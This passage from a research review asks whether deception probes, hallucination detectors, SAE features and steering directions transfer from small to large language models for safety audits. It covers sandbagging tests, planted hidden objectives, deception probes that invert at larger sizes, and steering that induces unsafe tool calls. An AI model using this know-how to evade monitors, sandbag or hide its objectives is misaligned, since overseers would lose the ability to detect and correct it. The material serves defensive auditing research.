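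Kumar trained each probe to tell honest from deceptive answers for one kind of deception, then tested it on another kind in the same model. Kumar trained new probes for every model and did not transfer any between model sizes.

Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive answer as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

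On the kind of deception they were trained on, all the probes scored at least 0.98. On other kinds, the results varied a lot:

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | MASK | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Role-play | False answers | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| False answers | MASK | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| MASK | False answers | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

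The role-play probe ranks MASK answers well at 4B (0.854) and mostly backwards at 27B (0.222). With about 400 test answers, a gap this large can't be sampling noise. At 27B, the probe still picks up a difference between honest and deceptive MASK answers, but in the opposite direction, so a monitor built on it would mainly flag honest answers. If we reversed its output, it would score 0.778, nearly as high as the 1B model's probe.

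The third row shows that extrapolating from a few sizes is risky. A probe trained on false answers ranks MASK backwards at 1B, 4B and 27B, but works fairly well at 12B. Testing only the 1B and 4B models would have suggested that it ranks MASK backwards at every size.

### Would a different layer fix the transfer?

A probe's best layer for one kind of deception may be a bad layer for another. Kumar checked this in the 12B and 27B models by retraining each probe on its original kind of deception, at the layer that worked best for the new kind. This lowered the average score across pairs from 0.711 to 0.663 at 12B and from 0.602 to 0.574 at 27B.

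I would put only moderate weight on this check. The starting averages should match the transfer scores Kumar reports for the same models, but the reported scores average about 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B. Changing the layer didn't help on average, but Kumar also doesn't give the retrained score for the most striking pair, the role-play probe on MASK, so we don't know how the change affected it.

In another experiment, Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, and applied the probes for false answers without retraining them. Average AUROC was 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B, so the largest model's probe was no better than guessing. Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data. On the other four styles, the new probes scored 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B, and Kumar concludes that the decline with size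 was entirely due to narrow training data.

The comparison probes in this second experiment also had no extra styles in their training data, but at 27B they averaged about 0.92 on the eight styles, compared with 0.485 before. Kumar explains that the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27. The 4B comparison probes also improved, to about 0.91, so the gap between the two sizes disappeared even without the extra training data. Adding styles raised the 27B average by only about 0.07.

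The probes are almost perfect at nearly every layer on ordinary answers, so results on those answers are no reason to prefer layer 34 to layer 27. Anyone who transfers a detector to a larger model should choose its layer using varied and difficult examples.

### What this means for a single "deception" feature

Kumar tested probes, not SAE features, and didn't transfer any between models. The results still matter for matching because a match depends on the text used to find it. Suppose a feature in the 4B model fires on deceptive answers in both role-play and MASK, and we use role-play conversations to look for the matching feature in the 27B model. The best match could have almost the same activations on those conversations and still fire mainly on the honest answers in MASK. We would discover this only by testing the 27B feature on each kind of deception separately.

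Kumar also argues that no single direction encodes deception, because the direction along which the activations vary most scores only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, since a linear probe also scores activations by projecting them onto one direction, and the probes for false answers reach at least 0.998. One direction is enough for one kind of deception, but the transfer scores show that the same direction often doesn't work for another kind. That finding is more relevant to anyone hoping to carry over a general deception feature.

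The probes evidently respond to the presence of an instruction to lie in the conversation, whether or not the model then lies. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly false answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. Kumar compared these answers with the real falsehoods at 4B and 27B, and the probes scored them just as highly. Detecting the instruction may be useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence that the models share a mechanism for lying.

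### Hallucination detectors

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) moved a detector of hallucinations (fluent but false answers) between models. They used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and seven sets of questions and tasks.

Ordinary detectors didn't carry over between model families. Detectors trained on the activations of some families scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on average when applied to a new one, which is close to guessing. The failure also occurred between three 8B models whose vectors are equally long, so differences in vector length don't explain it. The stitched probes described earlier did work on a larger model, but a learned map had first translated the activations.

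CHORD does not need such a map. It pads the vectors to a common length, cuts them into blocks, and looks at how the blocks differ across tokens, layers and positions in the vector. A neural network then turns these relations into a probability that the answer is true. CHORD uses relations because they may be similar in two models even if the individual entries mean different things. Training repeatedly treats one of the source models as unseen, which favours signals that work for more than one model.

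CHORD had an average AUROC of 0.804 on a model family absent from the training data, compared with 0.715 for the best method that needs no training. When Deng and colleagues grouped the models by size, a detector trained on the small models scored 0.766 on the large ones, and one trained on the large models scored 0.785 on the small ones. They caution that the groups also differ in the number of models and in the families they include, so the 0.02 difference doesn't show that detectors transfer more easily from large models to small ones.

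An AUROC of 0.766 means that the detector ranks about one in four pairs of true and false answers the wrong way round. That is accurate enough to choose which answers to check first, but not to trust any single verdict. CHORD doesn't identify a feature or direction that researchers could label, ablate or steer, so its success is little evidence of whether particular features match. It shows that a detector can carry over to larger models without any matched features.

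### Behaviour that the small model lacks

If a small model can't do something, it may have no feature for it, but matching will still produce candidate matches in the larger model for any related features. For example, a model too weak to plan a deception may still have a feature for the topic of deception. An auditor who relied on that feature's match would miss the larger model's mechanism for planning deception.

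Some evidence suggests that deception becomes easier to detect as models grow. According to Kumar, an earlier study by Boxo and colleagues found that probes performed near chance on 1.5B-parameter Qwen models but scored 0.8 to 0.9 on 7B to 14B models. Kumar's own probes scored 0.999 even on the 1B Gemma model. The results need not conflict, because Kumar's probes mostly detect an instruction to lie, and a very small model can represent that instruction even if it carries it out badly.

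The 1B model had the highest share of answers counted as successful lies, at 71%, compared with 62% for the 27B model. The count included any answer that didn't contain the correct one, so a small model's wrong answers would count as lies even if it didn't know the correct answer.

Kumar did guard against this when studying sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A question counted only if the model got it right under an honest prompt and wrong when told to underperform. Out of up to 2,000 questions, one qualified for each of the two smaller models and none for the two larger ones, which was too few to train a probe at any size. Kumar suggests that the prompts may have been too weak or the questions too hard, so the result doesn't prove that the models can't sandbag.

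A missing ability can also make a small model look safer to monitor than it is. Kumar notes that in the style experiment, the 1B model imitated the styles poorly, so its answers changed less and its probe kept some of its accuracy. The stress test was therefore weaker at that size, and passing it is little evidence about a larger model that can follow the same instructions properly.

A direction for a behaviour that a small model rarely shows can still transfer to a larger model, as long as researchers can find enough contrast between prompts to estimate it. Qwen3.5-9B made an unsafe tool call in only 2 of the 2,560 answers that Bonás and colleagues used to choose a layer, but the direction estimated from it raised the 27B model's rate of unsafe tool calls from 0% to 76%.

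To get more contrast, Bonás and colleagues also compressed each small model to 4-bit precision. This made the Qwen and Ministral models comply with harmful requests more often, but made Llama comply less. They then used the compressed copy's behaviour to label the original model's activations. Steering the original model with the resulting direction had nearly the same effect as steering it with a direction based on its own behaviour. When only a few scenarios were available, the copy's labels let them estimate a direction more often in the Qwen and Ministral models.

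Compression helps when a small model can produce a behaviour but doesn't, but it can't give the model an ability it never had. Researchers could instead train the behaviour into the small model, as Oozeer and colleagues did with backdoors, but a behaviour installed by fine-tuning may work differently from one that arises by itself in a larger model. It is safer to start from the smallest model that shows the behaviour without special training, even if that gives up most of the savings from using a small model.

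### The findings side by side

| Finding | Models | What moved between models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and backdoors (Oozeer and colleagues) | Llama, Qwen and Gemma families | steering vectors, mainly through a nonlinear map | predictable changes in output; affine maps mixed or negative |
| Refusal (Bello and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B to 9B | steering vector | about as effective as the 9B model's own, in a small test |
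| Capital letters, dogs, French (Bello and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B to 9B | SAE features | steering worked, but these aren't safety findings |
| Unsafe tool calls (Bonás and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, Ministral-3-8B to 14B, Llama-3.1-8B to 70B | steering direction | raised by 4 to 76 points, lowered by 8 and 35; a shuffled control raised them more at 70B |
| Doubt while reasoning (*VERS*) | Qwen3-1.7B to models up to 235B-A22B | steering direction | less doubt and shorter reasoning at every size |
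| Descriptions of activations (*VERS*) | Qwen3-1.7B to 8B and 30B-A3B | reading tool | partial: 33% to 39% of variance, against 63% in the 1.7B model |
| Deception (Kumar) | Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | nothing; new probes at each size | role-play probe on MASK: 0.80, 0.85, 0.43, 0.22 |
| Hallucination (Deng and colleagues) | small to large models, from a set of eight | a complete detector | AUROC of 0.766 |

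## How can an auditor use features carried over from a smaller model?

An auditor examining a large model for the first time may face a dictionary of 65,536 features or more. If someone has already catalogued a small model's safety-relevant features, the auditor can start with their matches in the larger model and use the small model's labels as drafts. If the larger model has no SAE yet, starting from the small model's SAE can speed up training, as Chen and colleagues found with stitching. The auditor can also compare the new model's features with those of models that researchers already understand, and look more closely at any that resemble none of them.

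Mistakes do little harm in these uses. A wrong match on a shortlist wastes a few minutes, and the auditor can discard a bad draft label after reading some examples. Mistakes matter much more once the auditor reports that the larger model has a certain feature, or that changing the feature changes the model's behavior.

### From a catalogue to a finding

An auditor could start from a catalogue of features like the one Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built in *Safe-SAIL*. They trained SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and labelled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

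To find these features, they used 10,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains the concept, and the other is a rewrite by a language model that removes the concept and changes as little else as possible. If a feature fires on C of the n prompts with the concept and on D of the n rewrites, then

precision = C / (C + D)

recall = C / n

and Weng and colleagues kept the features that exceeded a minimum on both. Since the pairs are plain text, an auditor can run pairs like these through a larger model without translating anything between activation spaces.

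The labels are rough. A label's score is the correlation between the feature's actual activations and a language model's predictions of them from the label. Labels from DeepSeek-R1, the best of three labelling models, averaged 0.33. A draft label from this catalogue may therefore be inaccurate even for the 3B model.

Weng and colleagues catalogued a single model and didn't match its features with another's. An auditor who wanted to take such a catalogue to a larger model could proceed like this:

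1. Search several layers of the larger model for each feature's best match, and repeat the search with shuffled texts and with a second SAE of the small model.
2. Test each match on fresh inputs, including near-miss prompts, and set a new cut-off for any feature that will serve as a detector.
3. Ablate and steer the matched features in both models, and compare the effects with those of control directions.
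4. Measure the behaviour of concern itself, and report the result along with the texts, layers and SAEs it depends on.

Suppose an auditor starts with 100 catalogued features and finds acceptable matches for 60 of them in the larger model. Of these matches, 45 still hold on new inputs, and 25 of those also pass the intervention tests.

| Stage | Features left | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|---|
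| Catalogue | 100 | these features respond to safety subjects in the small model |
| Match | 60 | the larger model has a candidate worth reading |
| Fresh inputs | 45 | the label or detector carries over, with measured error rates |
| Interventions | 25 | changing the feature has a similar effect in both models |

The 20 features that hold up on fresh inputs but fail the intervention tests may still be good detectors. Some of the 25 that pass may have done so by luck. If a useless feature has a 5% chance of passing, about two out of 45 useless features would pass, so the auditor should repeat the tests on new prompts before reporting anything.

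Precision measured on paired prompts also overstates how precise a detector will be in use. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of the prompts with the concept and 20% of those without it. Its precision on the pairs is 80%, but if only one in 1,000 real prompts contains the concept, 99.6% of the detector's alarms will be false.

### Why a missing match doesn't prove absence

It would be a mistake for the auditor in the example to conclude that the larger model lacks the other 40 features, as results from a single model show. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs on the MLP output of layer 17 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying only how many features could be active at once.

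| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Every row uses the same language model. An auditor who had only the last SAE would find no match for any catalogued feature, even though that SAE reconstructs the activations best. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety subjects occupy a small part of what the model represents, and that a less sparse SAE devotes fewer features to that part.

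A second SAE trained on the small model can help sort the features that have no match in the larger model. Suppose 75 of the 100 features recur in it, including all 60 that have a match. Then 25 of the 40 unmatched features may be unstable, and the auditor can concentrate on the other 15. For each of these, the auditor could train a linear probe on the larger model's activations using the same paired prompts. If the probe separates new pairs well, the larger model represents the difference and its SAE missed it. If the probe fails, it is more plausible that the larger model doesn't represent the difference, though the information could still be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

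A catalogue can have gaps even for the model it describes. Weng and colleagues asked the 3B model for the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each. Three catalogued features mostly tracked how confidently the model classed a site as adult. For onlyfans.com, the model was confident but the three features barely fired. Weng and colleagues think the model may have used features they hadn't observed, or may associate the site only weakly with explicit content. A monitor based on those three features would have missed this site, and so would one based on perfect matches for them in a larger model.

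### Dangers that exist only in the larger model

A search that starts from the small model's features can find a danger unique to the larger model only by accident, through a wrong match, however good the matching is. If an auditor matches each of 100 catalogued features to one feature in a dictionary of 65,536, at least 65,436 features remain unexamined. Safe-SAIL's catalogue, for instance, doesn't cover self-replication or deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

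An auditor can also search for features in the larger model that have no match in the smaller one, but this produces a very long list. If 60% of the larger model's 65,536 features had a match, about 26,000 would be left over, many of them only because of feature splitting. The auditor would need some way to shorten the list for it to be useful.

### A reference feature atlas

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes learning what several known models have in common, subtracting it from a new model's activations, and looking for features in what remains.

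They first train one dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of reference models. Let h₁ to hₖ be the panel models' activation vectors at the same place in a text. One encoder turns them into a single list of feature activations, and each model has its own decoder:

z = BatchTopK(E(h₁, …, hₖ))

ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can differ between tokens. Training minimises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), summed over the panel models. Researchers then label the features once.

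When a new model arrives, the atlas stays fixed. The auditor runs the panel and the new model on the same text, and fits only a linear decoder D* that predicts the new model's activation vector h* from the panel's code:

ĥ* = D*z

Feature 4,211 of the atlas now has a decoder vector in the new model, and the length of that vector indicates how strongly the new model's activations vary with the feature. Whatever the decoder can't predict is the residual,

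r = h* − D*z

and the auditor trains a small SAE on it. The features of this residual dictionary are new and need new labels.

SharedSAE gives an added model its own encoder, whereas the atlas computes z from the panel models alone. Whether an atlas feature fires therefore depends on how the panel models respond to the text, not on the new model's internal state. If the new model internally represents its answer as false but the text gives no hint of this, the atlas features can't reflect it, and any trace would have to be in the residual. The auditor also has to run the whole panel during the audit.

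### What the atlas leaves out

Wu and Che used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each with 65,536 features, and then attached the missing model to each atlas. The table compares each model's results as a panel member and as a newcomer. The last two columns show how much the model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces its activations.

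| Model | FVU in the panel | FVU held out | Added loss in the panel | Added loss held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

The atlas fails to explain most of the variance in the models' activations, 59% in Mistral and 73% in Qwen. Wu and Che interpret such gaps as a measure of how much of a model the panel does not cover, and they regard Qwen as the clear outlier.

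The FVU alone doesn't support this well. It rose by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, and some rise is unavoidable because a held-out model's own activations no longer enter the code. Qwen was also harder to reconstruct when it was in the panel, which Wu and Che connect with its massive activations. The added loss is better evidence because it shows that what the atlas misses in Qwen affects predictions far more than what it misses in Mistral.

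Even with these losses, some atlas features work in a model that the atlas never included. Wu and Che selected features that distinguish refusing a harmful request from complying with it, then steered with the new model's decoder vectors for those features. On 100 harmful prompts, refusals rose from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts.

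### Finding planted objectives

To test the residual dictionary, Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue odd objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained a residual dictionary on answers to prompts that brought out the objective and on matched control answers, then ranked its features by how much more strongly they fired on the objective-related answers than on the controls. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs (three random seeds for each of the two models). They also tried two alternatives on the Mistral versions.

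| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank of the best relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | about 53,000 tokens for the decoder, plus 360 transcripts | 1 |

The comparison may favour the residual dictionary, because it trained entirely on transcripts from the audit. For the dessert brand, these contained about 17,000 tokens, over half of them from answers to the audit prompts. The alternatives trained on 400 million tokens, which almost certainly included other text. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts might also have ranked the objective first. An auditor who read the top 20 features from either alternative would probably still have found the objective. The training figures also omit the 150 million tokens used to train the atlas, which is worthwhile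 only over several audits.

The test is also easier than a real audit. Wu and Che knew in advance which prompts to use, and the fine-tuned models expressed the objective in every answer to those prompts, so anyone who read the answers would have noticed it. The results show that the residual dictionary can isolate a behaviour the auditor can already elicit, but not that it can find one that ordinary testing misses.

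The features have a causal role in producing the planted content. Wu and Che combined the top six residual features into one direction and suppressed it while the models generated their answers. This cut the rate of planted content from 100% to zero, with an abrupt drop from 59% at a strength of 14 to zero at 16. They caution that such interventions can make answers generic, so they treat the result as a diagnosis, not a repair.

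### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also examined Qwen2.5-7B without planting anything. They compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones and found a cluster of residual features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights.

They then chose two sets of 20 political prompts and sampled 50 answers to each prompt. Before the intervention, Qwen refused every prompt in one set and used law-and-order framing in every answer to the other. Suppressing the cluster lowered these rates to 64% and 42%. Answers to 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed.

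The cluster evidently affects how Qwen writes about politics. But the controls were all non-political, so we can't tell whether the intervention changes this particular framing or political writing in general. The scoring used an automated rubric, and there was no known mechanism to check the features against.

Wu and Che stress that the result depends on which models are in the panel. All four reference models had Western developers, and if the panel had included a model closer to Qwen, the atlas might have absorbed the same framing. A fault that all the panel models share would also look normal. For example, if every reference model flattered its users, a new model's flattery might never appear in the residual. Wu and Che therefore ask auditors to state the panel, the texts and the layer with every finding.

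All five models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test transfer from small models to large ones. Researchers could build an atlas from small models and attach a large one. The residual would then include whatever only the large model represents, most of it presumably harmless, and the auditor would again have a long list to sort.

### Comparing two models directly

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also looks for features that set one model apart, using the version of a crosscoder that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In their main audit, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and reserved 6,553 features for each. Their figures show how much sorting such an audit needs:

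| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by a language model as possibly important | 251 | 351 |

Only a handful of the flagged features led to a finding. One Qwen feature controlled alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions. Qwen normally refused to discuss the events of June 1989 in Tiananmen Square, but suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. Steering either feature had almost no effect in the other model.

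In a second audit, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with an 8B DeepSeek model and unexpectedly found a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made up the text it was supposed to reproduce.

Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and often each model had its own reserved feature for the same subject. The two models also refused requests about these subjects in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore caution that a reserved feature indicates a distinct representation and doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept.

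The findings also varied between training runs. All five crosscoders of this type contained the Communist Party feature and four contained the American one, but features for narrower topics, such as Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three. So finding nothing in a single run is weak evidence that two models don't differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

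### Why not train a probe on the larger model?

An auditor who can match features in a large model has access to its activations, and could use them to train a probe or an SAE directly instead of carrying features over from a smaller model. This objection is hard to answer if the auditor knows which behaviour to look for and has labelled examples of it, because a probe needs only those examples and one pass through the model, and it introduces no matching errors.

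SAE features might still be worth using if they detected behaviour better than probes, but the evidence is mixed. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features outperformed classifiers based on the full activations in safety-related tasks. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found no such advantage for detecting deception. Both results come from SAEs trained on the model being tested, so a feature carried over from a smaller model would probably do worse.

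Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs steer models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) cites both sides. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who presented the AxBench benchmark in 2025, concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued the same year that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features.

An SAE trained on the larger model takes more work than a probe, and much of it comes after training. For each comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three high-end graphics processors for about a day to collect activations and one for another day to train a crosscoder. Labelling and related analysis then took about 500,000 queries to a commercial language model. Reusing a small model's labels could reduce the work in that last step.

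Carried-over features have a clearer advantage when labelled examples from the larger model are scarce. Suppose the larger model almost never lies in tests, while a small model often does. There may be too few lies to train a probe on the larger model, but the auditor can still take a feature that tracks lying in the small model and look up its match in the larger one. The auditor may also not know what to look for. A probe tests for one named property, whereas a shortlist or a residual dictionary can turn up properties that nobody had thought to test.

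An auditor can use both a probe and the carried-over feature, starting with the probe wherever there are enough examples to train one. Conversations on which the two disagree are good ones to read, because the tools were built from different evidence.

### Who has access to the activations?

Wu and Che point out that their method needs access to activations. Matching, stitching and crosscoders need it too, so an interface that returns only text isn't enough for any of these methods. Anyone with enough hardware has this access to models with open weights. For closed models, only the developer and any outside auditors or officials it authorizes have it.

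When the large model is closed, outside auditors can do part of the work on small open models, such as building a catalogue of features, validating them and writing the paired prompts. The developer could then run the prompts on its own model and match the features. But the auditors would have to trust the developer's report unless they could inspect the activations themselves. They would also often have to start from a model in another family, since the smaller models in the closed model's family may be closed too.

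Developers who audit their own models don't face this obstacle. Anthropic describes how it uses its access in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, this comparison traced how behaviour linked to evaluation awareness emerged. Anthropic also suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness and measured the effects in test scenarios.

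Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the "practical tools" it tried in the alignment assessment. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, and used gradients to estimate which features had a causal effect. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

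Anthropic trained the Mythos SAE on a snapshot of Mythos itself, not on a smaller model. The Sonnet 4.5 comparison followed representations between stages of the same model, which is much easier than carrying a finding from a small model to a large one.
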